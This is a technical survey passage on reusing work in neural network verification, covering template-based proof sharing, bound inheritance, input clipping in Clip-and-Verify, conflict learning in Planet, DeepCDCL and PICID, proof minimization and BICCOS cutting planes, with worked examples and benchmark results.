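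Zonotopes are unattractive as templates because testing whether one general zonotope lies inside another requires listing corners or faces, and their number can grow exponentially. The polyhedra used by some other verifiers would require solving a linear program for every test. With a box, the verifier adds up the absolute values in each row of A to get the half-width of each neuron's range, then makes two comparisons per neuron.

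The drawback is that some queries miss the template although a more detailed shape would have contained them. A miss only adds running time, because the verifier keeps the query's original zonotope and continues from it after a failed test. DeepZ and similar verifiers can therefore still prove every query that they could prove without templates, and they could prove more if a stronger verifier had checked the templates.

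### Which layer, and how many templates

A template near the input lets a matching query skip almost the whole network, but few queries match there. Near the output most provable queries match, and there is little left to skip. Fischer and colleagues measured both effects on an MNIST network with seven layers of 200 neurons and 2 × 2 patches:

| Layer of the template | Measured speed-up | Estimated speed-up if every query matched |
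|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 4.02 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.62 |

The method gets most of the possible benefit by the third layer, so better templates would help mainly at the first two. Fischer and colleagues chose to use templates at both the second and third layers, so a query that doesn't match a template at the second is checked again at the third. This reduced the time per image to 1.09 seconds. Adding a template at the fourth layer raised it to 1.14 seconds.

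They also used masks to create several templates per layer. A masked template comes from a region in which only some of the pixels may change. With fewer pixels changing, each can usually change more before the proof fails, so masked templates suit queries that change one part of the image a lot.

| Templates | Queries matched | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.14 |
| One, for the whole image | 94.1% | 1.11 |
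| Two, for the central 6 × 6 pixels and the border | 94.6% | 1.41 |
| Four, one for each quarter | 95.0% | 3.49 |

The second template matched about four more of the 729 patch positions but added 0.3 seconds, roughly the time the ordinary verifier needs for 100 positions. With four templates, verification was slower than with none. The verifier could prove only 97.0% of the patch queries on this network, with or without templates, so the first template left very few provable queries for the others to match.

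### Patches, geometric changes and scattered pixels

For 2 × 2 patches, proof sharing ran between 1.2 and 2 times as fast as DeepZ alone on the four networks that Fischer and colleagues tested. The speed-ups were smaller on the CIFAR-10 networks than on the MNIST ones. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the verifier could prove 42.2% of all queries, and 33.7% of all queries matched a template. A query that the verifier can't prove will never match a template, so it always requires both the containment test and the full propagation. With 3 × 3 patches, the speed-ups were about 1.6 on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10.

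These networks were favourable cases. Fischer and colleagues had trained them to be provably resistant to patches, and the CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 48% of unmodified images correctly.

Geometric changes gave the largest gains. One experiment allowed rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction, together with changes of 10% in contrast and 1% in brightness. A single region covering all these changes is too coarse, so the verifier divides the range of angles into pieces and proves each separately.

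| Pieces | Images proved | Pieces matched | Seconds without templates | Seconds with one template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 73.1% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 91% | 91.0% | 9.29 | 3.81 |
| 8 | 93% | 94.2% | 20.64 | 7.48 |
| 10 | 95% | 94.9% | 38.50 | 13.38 |

The speed-up rises from 1.6 to 2.9 as the pieces get smaller, because more of them match and the time spent building the template is spread over more work. The absolute time still rises steeply, so someone who needs only the 91% of images proved with six pieces would do better to use six, even without templates, than ten with them.

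A wider range of angles needs more templates. Most pieces of a rotation range don't contain the original image, so Fischer and colleagues divided the range into equal parts, one per template, and built each template around the image rotated to the middle of its part. For rotations of up to 40 degrees either way, cut into 200 pieces, one template matched 38.0% of the pieces and three matched 58.5%. The time fell from 11.79 seconds to 9.15 with one template and to 8.34 with three. Here the extra templates saved more time than they took to build, because images rotated by 30 degrees in opposite directions have much less in common than two images that differ in one patch.

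The results for scattered pixels are less consistent. Das and colleagues placed one template at each of the second and third layers, as earlier work had done, and used them in proofs that no change to any three pixels alters the label. Each query covers a larger set of pixels and may allow 100 or more to change. Verification with templates ran between 0.86 and 1.91 times as fast as without them. The best result came from an MNIST network trained for provable resistance to patches, where 87% of queries matched a template. On networks trained with ordinary adversarial examples, fewer than 1% matched, and the templates made every run slower. The paper also proposes a way to predict such failures from a small sample of queries, and mentions earlier work that transferred templates to networks with rounded weights.

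### The weakness on convolutional layers

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every value from the previous layer, so a change to any part of the image affects the whole layer at once. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives values from only a small neighbourhood, so a change to one patch produces wide ranges in the few neurons near it and leaves the others fixed. If the template comes from a region that changed other pixels, its ranges for the neurons near the patch may have zero width, and the containment test must then fail. Fischer and colleagues therefore expected matches on convolutional networks only at later layers, after the network has combined information from across the image, but they did not test this.

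Das and colleagues did include convolutional networks, but verification ran at only 0.99 to 1.08 times the original speed, even though between 53% and 75% of queries matched. The match rate may be high because these queries change pixels all over the image. Skipping the remaining layers after a match saved almost nothing, probably because the early convolutional layers take most of the time and the verifier has to run them before it can test for a match. A high subsumption rate is therefore poor evidence of a speed-up for these networks.

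### Templates for images the verifier has not seen

All the templates so far came from the image under test. Fischer and colleagues also built some in advance from training images, to use on new images. For each digit, they grouped similar shapes at the third and fourth layers of a five-layer network, enclosed each group in a box, and kept the box if an exact solver could prove it safe. They then merged boxes wherever the merged box was still provable.

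With up to 25 templates per digit and layer, 59.2% of the test images matched a template when each pixel could change by 0.05. Verifying the test set took 243 seconds instead of 292, or 17% less, not counting the time to build the templates. The reduction is small for such a high match rate because the templates are so close to the end of the network. Adding linear constraints to cut off unsafe corners allowed larger boxes and raised the match rate to 64.3%, but it also slowed the containment test, and the total time rose to 246 seconds.

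### Inheriting bounds within one search

Splitting a query only adds constraints, so the parent's bounds also hold for its children, and the simplest kind of reuse is to keep those bounds unchanged. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing verifiers usually do this for the hidden layers, computing their bounds once at the start and afterwards working only on the output bound. Hidden neurons outnumber outputs by orders of magnitude, so improving all their bounds in every subproblem would take far more computation than the improvement is worth.

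Inherited bounds require no new computation, but they may be far too wide for a small piece of the region. In the two-neuron example at e = 1.2, the root bounds give y ≤ x₁ + 2.4. If the verifier splits the input square at x₁ = 0, this inherited relaxation gives y ≤ 2.4 on the left half, which is enough to verify that half. On the right half it gives y ≤ 3.6, the same as at the root. Recomputing the bounds there would put both ReLU inputs between −1.2 and 2.4 and reduce the limit on y to 3.2.

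Splitting the input further doesn't help if the triangle relaxations stay the same. However thin the slice next to x₁ = 1.2, the inherited relaxation still allows y = 3.6 there, so the search never finishes. Recomputing the bounds for the slice from 1.125 to 1.2 lowers the upper bound on y to about 2.47, which is enough to verify that slice. Verifiers that split the input region therefore normally rerun bound propagation on each piece. Splitting on ReLU phases avoids the problem because it removes triangles.

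As a compromise between keeping the old numbers and recomputing everything, a verifier can store the linear functions behind its bounds. Bound propagation expresses each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the input, then evaluates those functions over the input box to get numbers. The verifier can evaluate the stored functions again over a child's smaller box, which takes little more than one multiplication per input and neuron. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Full propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluating the stored functions takes 0.3 seconds. The results are looser than fresh bounds in deeper layers because the functions still contain triangle relaxations built for the parent.

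### Restarting a linear program

Some verifiers bound each subproblem by solving a linear program. A child subproblem's program is nearly the same as its parent's, so the solver can start from the parent's solution instead of from scratch, which is called a warm start.

The parent's optimal point often violates the child's new constraints, but the multipliers that proved the parent's bound remain valid, just as a certificate does further down the tree. The dual simplex method starts from these multipliers and exchanges constraints one at a time until it reaches the new optimum.

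At the root of the example, the solver proves y ≤ 3.6 by putting a multiplier of 1 on each neuron's triangle and on x₁ ≤ 1.2. In the branch where the first neuron is inactive, those multipliers still prove y ≤ 3.6. The solver then replaces the first triangle with the equation a₁ = 0 and uses the limit −x₂ ≤ 1.2, which gives y ≤ 2.4 and closes the branch. It keeps the second triangle and the limit on x₁ from the root solution, but reduces the multiplier on that limit.

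The solver reaches the same optimum with or without a warm start, so the final bound is just as tight. The verifier does have to store the parent's solution, including which constraints held with equality. Warm starting also works best when the triangle relaxations stay fixed, because if the child recomputes its neuron bounds, the slopes change and the solver has more to repair.

How much time this can save depends on which steps take the solver longest. Zhou and colleagues ran the commercial solver Gurobi inside their search on one query about an aircraft collision-avoidance network, solving over 30 million linear programs in total. Each round took an average of 2.50 seconds when Gurobi solved to the optimum and 2.08 seconds when it stopped after one simplex iteration. They attribute the high fixed overhead to simplifying the problem and preparing the first solution. In that setting, a warm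 start that only reduced the number of iterations could save at most about 17% of the time. To save more, it would also have to keep the solver's prepared data. Zhou and colleagues did not compare warm and cold starts, and they chose to replace the solver.

### Clipping the input region

Bound propagation gives a linear function that bounds the output from one side. Verifiers ordinarily find its worst value over the box, check whether that value proves the property, and discard the function if it doesn't. Clip-and-Verify keeps the function because it often proves part of the box safe even when it can't prove the whole box safe, and the search can ignore that part from then on.

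In the example at e = 1.2, the function y ≤ x₁ + 2.4 restricts counterexamples to x₁ ≥ 0.1, as before. If the verifier cuts away the rest and computes new bounds, it gets a better function and can cut again. Repeating this gives:

| Remaining range of x₁ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| −1.2 to 1.2 | 3.60 |
| 0.1 to 1.2 | 3.15 |
| 0.723 to 1.2 | 2.80 |
| 1.021 to 1.2 | 2.57 |
| 1.164 to 1.2 | 2.44 |

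The last bound is below 2.5, so the query is UNSAT without any splits. This table shows the step repeated until it stops helping, but Clip-and-Verify clips once in each round of branch and bound.

Splits on phases supply constraints too. Zhou and colleagues work through a network with output

f = ReLU(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6) − ReLU(5x₁ − x₂ − 7),

where x₁ lies between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. The property is that f is never negative. Write z₁ and z₂ for the inputs of the two ReLUs. The initial bounds put z₂ between −13 and 5, so the second neuron is unstable, and the lower bound on f is about −3.2.

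Suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron and considers the inactive case, z₁ ≤ 0. If it keeps the old triangle for the second neuron, the best bound it can get on f is about −2.8, and it has to split again. Clipping avoids this second split. The constraint z₁ ≤ 0 means that x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is at most 1, and similarly x₂ must be at least 5/7. Over this smaller box z₂ is at most about −2.7, so the second neuron is inactive as well. Both ReLU outputs are then zero, and so is f.

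This is relaxed clipping. For each input, the verifier sets all the other inputs to the values that leave it the most room, and solves for the new limit. For a constraint aᵀx + c ≤ 0 on a box with centre m and half-widths r, the new upper limit on an input xᵢ with aᵢ > 0 is

(−c − Σ(aⱼmⱼ − |aⱼ|rⱼ)) / aᵢ,

where the sum covers all the other inputs. If aᵢ is negative, the same formula gives a lower limit. With one constraint, this produces the smallest box that contains every remaining point. With several constraints, the verifier applies them in parallel and keeps the tightest limit for each input. It then evaluates the stored functions for every neuron over the new box.

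The loss of precision comes from the box. The points that satisfy z₁ ≤ 0 form a region with a sloping edge, and the box around it includes points on the wrong side of the edge. Complete clipping avoids this by using the constraint directly on the bound of a neuron. In the example, z₁ ≤ 0 implies

z₂ ≤ z₂ − 5z₁ = 34x₂ − 37 ≤ −3,

which is the exact maximum. The multiplier 5 is the one that cancels x₁. The only other multiplier worth trying cancels x₂, and it gives a much worse bound.

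In general, the smallest value of a linear function aᵀx + c on the box, subject to gᵀx + h ≤ 0, is the largest value over β ≥ 0 of

(a + βg)ᵀm − Σ|aⱼ + βgⱼ|rⱼ + c + βh.

This expression is piecewise linear in β, and its slope changes only where some aⱼ + βgⱼ is zero. The algorithm sorts those points and finds the one where the slope stops being positive, which takes time proportional to n log n for n inputs. With several constraints, the algorithm adjusts one multiplier at a time and may not reach the optimum, but any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. On the collision-avoidance query, it took 0.0028 seconds per round, about 880 times faster than Gurobi limited to ten iterations, with a similar average error.

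Zhou and colleagues split the box first and then apply the parent's constraint to each half separately. This cuts away more than clipping the parent before the split would, because in a smaller box the other inputs can offset less of each input's effect on the constraint.

### What clipping saved

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and ran it on three competition benchmarks that need input splitting. The networks in lsnc control physical systems, those in acasxu produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, and those in nn4sys perform tasks inside computer systems. Each entry gives the number of subproblems in millions and the total time for the queries the tool proved.

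| Method | lsnc | acasxu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 (115 s) | 7.15 (281 s) | 4.44 (1,581 s) |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 (99 s) | 3.12 (151 s) | 2.69 (1,194 s) |
| Relaxed clipping after the split | 66.4 (98 s) | 2.56 (150 s) | 2.30 (1,166 s) |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 (84 s) | 1.53 (169 s) | 2.14 (2,846 s) |

The number of subproblems that clipping removes is a poor measure of the time it saves. On lsnc, complete clipping reduced subproblems by 96%, the best-known figure from this work, but reduced time by only 27% because each remaining subproblem took much longer. On nn4sys, it removed half of the subproblems but made verification 80% slower. Relaxed clipping saved time on lsnc, nn4sys and acasxu, and on acasxu it was also faster than complete clipping.

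Complete clipping does better on harder queries. In their conference slides, Zhou and colleagues report times for three proofs that a neural controller stabilises a physical system. For a pole balanced on a cart, the time fell from 1,602 seconds to 484 with relaxed clipping and to 142 with complete clipping. For a simulated quadrotor, the original tool timed out after three days, while relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping about 22. When the quadrotor had to be stable over a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

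For image classifiers, where the search splits on phases, clipping helps mostly by proving more queries. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the number of proved queries rose from 119 to 126, and the average number of subproblems per proved query fell from about 1,536 to 153, but the average time fell only from 8.15 to 6.59 seconds. On a small vision transformer, whose layers include functions other than ReLU, the average time halved from 22.0 to 10.8 seconds. These averages cover only the queries that each version proved, so the averages with clipping include some harder queries.

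Clip-and-Verify ranks the unstable neurons by how much their relaxation error is likely to affect the output, and applies complete clipping only to the highest-ranked ones in each layer. On one CIFAR-10 network, clipping 20 neurons per layer reduced the average number of subproblems by 27% and proved two more queries, while the time was almost unchanged, going from 4.20 to 4.24 seconds. Clipping all of them reduced subproblems by 69% but doubled the time, and one query timed out. Memory use also limits complete clipping, because it grows with the product of the number of subproblems in a batch, the neurons in the widest layer and the number of constraints. Relaxed clipping needs much less memory, but its boxes tend to become looser as the number of inputs grows.

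Zhou and colleagues reuse constraints only within one run, but a cache could also keep them for refinements. Storing the bound y ≤ x₁ + 2.4 instead of the cut x₁ ≥ 0.1 would let the verifier recompute the cut when the unsafe region changes. For example, if outputs of 2.3 or more are unsafe, the cut becomes x₁ ≥ −0.1.

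## Extracting reusable evidence from closed branches

When a verifier closes a branch, the phases it fixed form a conflict. Often only some of those phases were needed to close the branch, and leaving out the others makes the conflict stronger. In a network with n unstable neurons, a conflict of k phases rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ phase combinations, so removing one phase doubles the number. Shrinking a conflict from 20 phases to 5 rules out 32,768 times as many combinations.

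### Recording every decision on the path

Storing the whole path as a conflict takes no extra computation, but the conflict is useless in the search tree that produced it. Every other branch takes the opposite phase at some split on that path, so it can never contain the conflict. A stored path helps only a search that splits in a different order, such as the same search after a restart, another search running in parallel, or a later query. Ehlers, whose tool Planet combined a SAT solver with a linear-programming solver, stored conflicts partly so that they would survive restarts.

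A path can include more splits than are needed to close its branch. In the two-neuron network at e = 1.2, one leaf has the first neuron active and the second inactive. The second neuron being inactive is enough to close the branch, because a₂ is then zero, a₁ is at most 2.4 anywhere in the region, and unsafe outputs begin at 2.5. So {second inactive} is a conflict by itself. The verifier recorded {first active, second inactive} only because it split on the first neuron first.

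### Searching for the phases that matter

Ehlers shortened conflicts with elastic filtering, an established method for finding small infeasible sets of linear constraints. The method gives each decision on the path a slack variable, which measures how far a solution violates that decision. The solver minimises a weighted sum of the slacks, then fixes the largest slack at zero to make its decision strict, and solves again. This repeats until no solution remains, at which point the strict decisions form a conflict.

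In the leaf above, let s₁ be the amount by which a₁ may exceed z₁, and s₂ the amount by which a₂ may exceed zero. An unsafe output requires a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5, and a₁ cannot exceed 2.4, so s₂ must be at least 0.1. The solution with the smallest total slack has s₂ = 0.1 and s₁ = 0. The filter then fixes s₂ at zero, which leaves the program with no solution. It has reduced the conflict to {second inactive} by solving two linear programs.

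Ehlers observed that filtered clauses were much shorter than unfiltered ones. Filtering requires solving up to one linear program for every decision on the path, and Planet already spent most of its time on linear programming. Planet also derived constraints from branches that stayed open. It minimised the sum of the undecided ReLU outputs, and if the minimum was above zero, at least one of those neurons had to be active in any counterexample on that branch.

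*DEEPCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) moves elastic filtering out of the main search and into separate threads. Solver threads explore the tree with a SAT solver and the verifier Marabou. When a solver thread closes a branch, it stores the whole path as a conflict and puts a copy in a shared pool. Analyser threads take paths from the pool, shorten them by filtering, and share the results with every solver thread. They process only the most recent path, so old ones don't pile up.

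Before looking for a conflict, the analysers also check whether all the decisions together make the linear program infeasible. The decisions may not do so, because the program uses the initial constraints, while the verifier may have closed the branch with tighter bounds. Without this check, the filter would work through every decision before finding nothing to extract. The analysers then use a binary search to find the conflict faster.

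One of their MNIST queries shows how short conflicts combine. Call three of the neurons a, b and c:

1. The tool learns that a cannot be active.
2. It learns the conflict {a inactive, b active}, so b must be inactive.
3. It returns to the top of the tree and adds that fact. Marabou's bounds then imply that c is inactive too.
4. It learns the conflict {a inactive, c inactive}, which leaves no possibilities, so the query is UNSAT.

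DeepCDCL visited 17 states in this search and Marabou visited 179.

On 180 queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, DeepCDCL solved 47 more UNSAT queries than Marabou and 2 more SAT ones. It was more than ten times as fast on 24 queries. On MNIST it solved 4 more UNSAT queries but 6 fewer SAT ones. Liu and colleagues explain that it solved fewer SAT queries because a DeepCDCL thread that enters a subtree without counterexamples stays there until it has proved this, while Marabou's threads spread out over more of the tree.

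These figures reflect more than clause learning, because DeepCDCL also splits the input region a limited number of times and uses a slimmed-down version of Marabou's data structures. The evaluation does not disable these changes one at a time.

### Reading the conflict off the certificate

A Farkas certificate already identifies the constraints that closed the branch, so no further linear programs are necessary. This is the approach that Isac and colleagues take in PICID, which connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. Marabou's certificate is a list of weights on the network's equations. PICID turns it into a conflict as follows:

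1. Add up the weighted equations to get one coefficient per variable.
2. A positive coefficient means that the proof uses the variable's upper bound, and a negative one means that it uses the lower bound. Ignore variables with a coefficient of zero.
3. Look up where each of these bounds came from. If it came from the original query, do nothing. If it came from a decision, add that decision to the conflict. If it came from a lemma, put the lemma on a list.
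4. Remove from the list any lemmas that the proof can do without.
5. Repeat the analysis on the proof of each remaining lemma, looking only at lemmas learned before it, and add whatever decisions turn up.

Step 5 is necessary because a lemma learned deep in the tree may rest on decisions that do not appear directly in the certificate. PICID saves the result for each lemma, so it analyses each one only once. It runs the same procedure when tightened bounds imply a phase, because the SAT solver needs the earlier decisions that led to that implication.

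In the two-neuron proof from the PICID paper, the certificate for the branch where the first neuron is active gives

i₁ − 3i₂ − i₃ + d₁ − d₂ + o = 0.

The proof therefore uses six bounds:

| Bound | Origin |
|---|---|
| i₁ ≤ 1 | Input region |
| i₂ ≥ 0 | Input region |
| i₃ ≥ 0 | Input region |
| d₁ ≤ 0 | Decision that the first neuron is active |
| d₂ ≥ 0 | True of every ReLU |
| o ≤ −2 | Unsafe output region |

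The only decision among the six bounds is about the first neuron, so the conflict is {first active}. On the other branch, the certificate gives o + f₁ − f₂ = 0, where f₁ and f₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs. But the left side is at most −2, and the proof uses the decision f₁ ≤ 0. This gives the conflict {first inactive}, and the SAT solver combines the two conflicts to prove that the query is UNSAT.

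The path here had only one decision, so there was nothing to shorten. Suppose instead that the verifier had split on the second neuron first and reached a leaf where both were active, so that the stored path contained two phases. Making the second neuron active adds an upper bound on d₂, but the certificate uses only the lower bound, so PICID would still return {first active}.

Reading a conflict from a certificate takes much less computation than elastic filtering, but the conflict can be longer. For the leaf of the running example with the first neuron active and the second inactive, the certificate given earlier uses a₁ = x₁ + x₂, which holds only when the first neuron is active. PICID's method would therefore keep both phases. Another certificate for the same leaf uses a₁ ≤ 2.4 instead and would give the conflict {second inactive}. The algorithm analyses whichever certificate the solver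 returns and does not search for a better one.

### Removing lemmas that a proof does not need

Step 4 comes from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, which is about shrinking Marabou's proofs. Marabou stores every lemma as soon as it derives it, but many are not used in the final proof. The main method starts from the certificates at the leaves, traces which lemmas they use, and deletes the rest.

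A second step exploits slack in the certificates. If the weighted sum comes to at most −2, the proof still works after some of its bounds have loosened by less than 2 in total. In one of the paper's examples, the sum is

−f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y,

where the f variables are never negative and y is at most −1. A lemma supplies the bound b₃ ≤ 0, which makes the sum at most −2. With the original bound b₃ ≤ 1, the sum is at most −1. That is still a contradiction, so the proof doesn't need the lemma.

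The algorithm tries lemmas in increasing order of their contribution to the sum, which removes as many as possible from each certificate. The printed version continues while the total loosening is less than or equal to the slack, but an implementation needs a strict inequality at a leaf, because a sum of exactly zero is not a contradiction.

A variant first tries to remove the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, since removing them may make those other lemmas unnecessary too. The table compares the methods on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of five hours and 16 GB of memory per query. The averages cover only queries that every version solved. Proof size is the total number of lemmas and leaves.

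| Version | Average proof size | Checking time | Verification time | UNSAT queries solved | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every lemma | 302,021 | 66 s | 266 s | 82 | 57 |
| Delete unused lemmas | 59,231 | 8.7 s | 300 s | 107 | 0 |
| Also use slack, smallest contribution first | 52,890 | 7.8 s | 295 s | 104 | 11 |
| Also use slack, most dependencies first | 53,145 | 8.2 s | 288 s | 96 | 20 |

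Deleting unused lemmas accounts for most of the reduction in proof size. It made verification 13% slower on the queries included in the averages, but let the tool solve 25 more UNSAT queries because it no longer ran out of memory on them. Also using slack made proofs even smaller, but the tool solved fewer queries.

The variant in the last row reduced proof size by 37% to 82% across the six benchmarks. The smallest reduction was on a wine classifier that uses other activation functions besides ReLU. On that benchmark, every version that deleted lemmas solved between 160 and 162 UNSAT queries, compared with 163 for the original.

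In clause learning, removing a lemma also removes any decisions that only that lemma depended on. PICID's conflict always keeps the decisions that a certificate uses directly, even if the certificate has enough slack to remain valid without them.

### How PICID performed

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that also writes proofs in the standard Alethe format. The networks were small, with 64 to 1,024 neurons. The benchmarks covered ACAS Xu, MNIST, CERSYVE (safety certificates for control systems) and SafeNLP (text classifiers). The table gives the number of UNSAT queries each tool solved and, in brackets, its average time on those that all the tools solved.

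| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou | PICID | PICID on 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 (522 s) | 95 (226 s) | 110 (128 s) |
| CERSYVE | 20 | 7 (174 s) | 8 (64 s) | 10 (30 s) |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 202 (94 s) | 246 (19 s) | 263 (9 s) |
| MNIST | 540 | 165 (343 s) | 209 (75 s) | 215 (50 s) |

On a single core, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast on UNSAT queries. Its results on SAT queries were mixed. On MNIST, it solved 25 instead of 36, and it took about 50% longer on those that both tools solved. DeepCDCL had shown the same weakness on MNIST.

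The comparison doesn't isolate the value of reading conflicts from certificates, because PICID also searches and chooses splits differently, and no configuration learned whole-path conflicts instead. NeuralSAT, which also learns clauses but uses faster bounding methods, solved 135 UNSAT queries on ACAS Xu, compared with PICID's 95. However, only 58 of NeuralSAT's proofs passed checking, while 94 of PICID's did.

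An independent program called Carcara checked PICID's proofs. On a single core, PICID gave 558 UNSAT answers, 54 of them during preprocessing, which produces no proof. Of the other 504 proofs, 500 passed, two failed, and two contained holes, meaning steps that PICID had left unproved. The paper's figure of more than 99% covers only these 504 proofs. Of all the UNSAT answers, 90% had a proof that passed.

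One of PICID's UNSAT answers on CERSYVE was wrong, and its proof had holes. The holes correspond to the parts of the search where numerical error may have caused the mistake. A verifier that stores conflicts should therefore exclude any conflict whose proof has a hole, since a single false conflict can make every search that uses it miss a counterexample.

### Turning conflicts into linear constraints

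A SAT solver can use a clause to fix a phase only after the search has fixed all the other phases in the clause. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) turns a conflict into a cut, which can tighten the linear relaxation before those other phases are all fixed. The method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN.

Give each unstable neuron an indicator p, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The relaxation lets p take any value in between and replaces the top side of the triangle with two constraints:

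a ≤ up and a ≤ z − l(1 − p).

Without further constraints on p, these allow exactly the same values of a and z as the triangle. Cuts make the difference because they link the indicators of different neurons. For a conflict in which the neurons in a set A are active and those in a set I are inactive, the cut is

Σ pᵢ (over A) − Σ pᵢ (over I) ≤ |A| − 1.

In the running example, the leaf where both neurons are active gives p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. Since a₁ ≤ 2.4p₁ and a₂ ≤ 2.4p₂, it follows that

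y ≤ 2.4(p₁ + p₂) ≤ 2.4.

The bound at the root falls from 3.6 to below 2.5, so the query is UNSAT with no further splits. A SAT solver given the equivalent clause, "the neurons are not both active", would still have to examine the remaining cases.

However, the verifier gets this benefit only if it returns to the root. The two branches still open each have one neuron inactive, so they already satisfy the cut. Zhou and colleagues found that this is why cuts from whole paths don't help an ordinary search, and they used two remedies.

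The first is to shorten the conflict. BICCOS scores each split on the path by how much it improved the bound, then tentatively drops the lowest-scoring splits, except any whose sign condition (z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0) has a positive multiplier in the bound. It then recomputes the bound with the remaining splits. If the branch still closes, the shorter conflict is valid, and BICCOS tries to shorten it further.

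On the leaf with the first neuron active and the second inactive, the first split left the bound at 3.6 and the second reduced it to 2.4. The bound doesn't need either sign condition, so BICCOS can drop the first split. The new bound is still 2.4, and the conflict becomes {second inactive}. Each attempt takes one round of bound propagation, which requires much less computation than solving a linear program.

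BICCOS also merges cuts. For example, the conflicts {first active, second active} and {first active, second inactive} give the cuts p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 and p₁ − p₂ ≤ 0. Adding them gives 2p₁ ≤ 1, and since p₁ is either 0 or 1 in a real counterexample, it must be 0.

The other remedy is to grow several small trees before the main search, each with different splits. Suppose one tree splits on the first neuron and another on the second. Each closes its inactive branch, which gives the cuts p₁ ≥ 1 and p₂ ≥ 1. Together, these cuts force both neurons to be active, so y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.4 and the query is finished. After a short time, BICCOS continues with the tree it has expanded most often and keeps only the cuts from the others. The main search then explores shallow branches first, because their conflicts start with fewer phases.

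### What the cuts achieved

Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with two other methods in α,β-CROWN. β-CROWN uses no cuts, while GCP-CROWN takes general-purpose cuts from an integer programming solver. The table gives the number of queries proved, and the last column gives the most that any tool could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
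| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters, far more than PICID can handle. Integer programming solvers cannot produce useful cuts for networks that large, and GCP-CROWN did no better than β-CROWN on them. BICCOS proved a few more queries on each benchmark, and its average time per proved query on the 2024 TinyImageNet queries fell from 28.9 to 13.9 seconds.

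On the smaller oval22 networks, most of the gain came from the integer programming solver. With cuts from closed branches alone, BICCOS proved 22 queries. Growing several trees reduced this to 21, and adding the solver's cuts raised it to 26. The average time was more than double β-CROWN's, partly because the newly proved queries were harder.

Cuts from closed branches helped more on CNN-B-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network, raising the share of queries proved from 47.5% to 52.0%. Growing several trees added another half a percentage point. GCP-CROWN proved 49.0% of queries, and the full combination proved 54.5%.

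Zhou and colleagues call their cuts globally valid, meaning valid for every subproblem of the same query. The cuts may not hold for other queries, because the bounds that closed the branch depend on the original query's property and input region.

### Exact reasoning only on violated neurons

Gokavarapu's incremental certificate learning design combines conflicts with linear constraints. Each search node has an input region, a set of fixed phases, and a store of linear constraints. The verifier first tightens the linear relaxation as far as it can. If this doesn't close the node, it runs the network on the input from a solution of the relaxation. If the output is unsafe, the verifier returns SAT. Otherwise it may apply exact reasoning to a few neurons, and it splits the node if the node is still open.

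It chooses those neurons by looking for where the solution breaks the ReLU equation. Suppose that, for the running example at e = 1.2, the relaxation returns the input (1.2, 0) with a₁ = a₂ = 1.8. Both ReLUs receive 1.2, so both values are too high by 0.6, and the relaxation's output is 3.6 while the network's real output is 2.4.

The verifier now encodes one neuron exactly, say the first, and leaves the other relaxed. An exact solver might return (1.2, 1.2) with a₁ = 2.4 and a₂ = 1.2. The first neuron's output is now correct, but the second's should be zero. When both neurons are encoded exactly, there is no solution, so the node closes.

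Every round adds at least one neuron, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of unstable neurons. Ideally, a few rounds will be enough. If a partly exact encoding has no solution, the fully exact one has none either, so it is safe to stop early.

Gokavarapu's theorem allows for a solution that satisfies every ReLU equation but is not a counterexample, and the verifier must then split. This can't happen in exact arithmetic. The solver's constraints require an unsafe output, so a solution that matches the real network must be a counterexample. An implementation that reaches this case has a rounding error or a bug.

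When a node closes, its certificate can produce a conflict clause or a linear lemma, which goes into a store that all nodes share. The merge rule described earlier adds more lemmas by keeping the larger of the bounds from two halves of a region. Each half's own multipliers prove its bound.

In Gokavarapu's one-input example, adding y − 2x ≤ −1 and 2x ≤ 2 proves y ≤ 1 for x between ½ and 1. The merged lemma is also y ≤ 1, which already followed from the relaxation of the whole region.

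Merging can give a tighter bound than the root relaxation. When the running example is split at x₁ = 0, fresh relaxations of the two halves give upper bounds on y of 1.6 and 3.2, so the merged lemma is y ≤ 3.2. The root relaxation gives only y ≤ 3.6.

The paper contains proofs and this worked example, but no implementation or experiment. It proposes measures for a future evaluation, including how often a verifier reuses its lemmas. The main algorithm also needs a correction before use, because as printed it returns "unknown" instead of UNSAT when no nodes remain to be explored.

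### How widely the lemmas can be reused

Gokavarapu describes merged lemmas as valid for all network behaviour on the parent region. The proof assumes that every real behaviour of the network satisfies the constraint store. But the store contains the unsafe output condition, so the assumption is false for every input whose output is safe.

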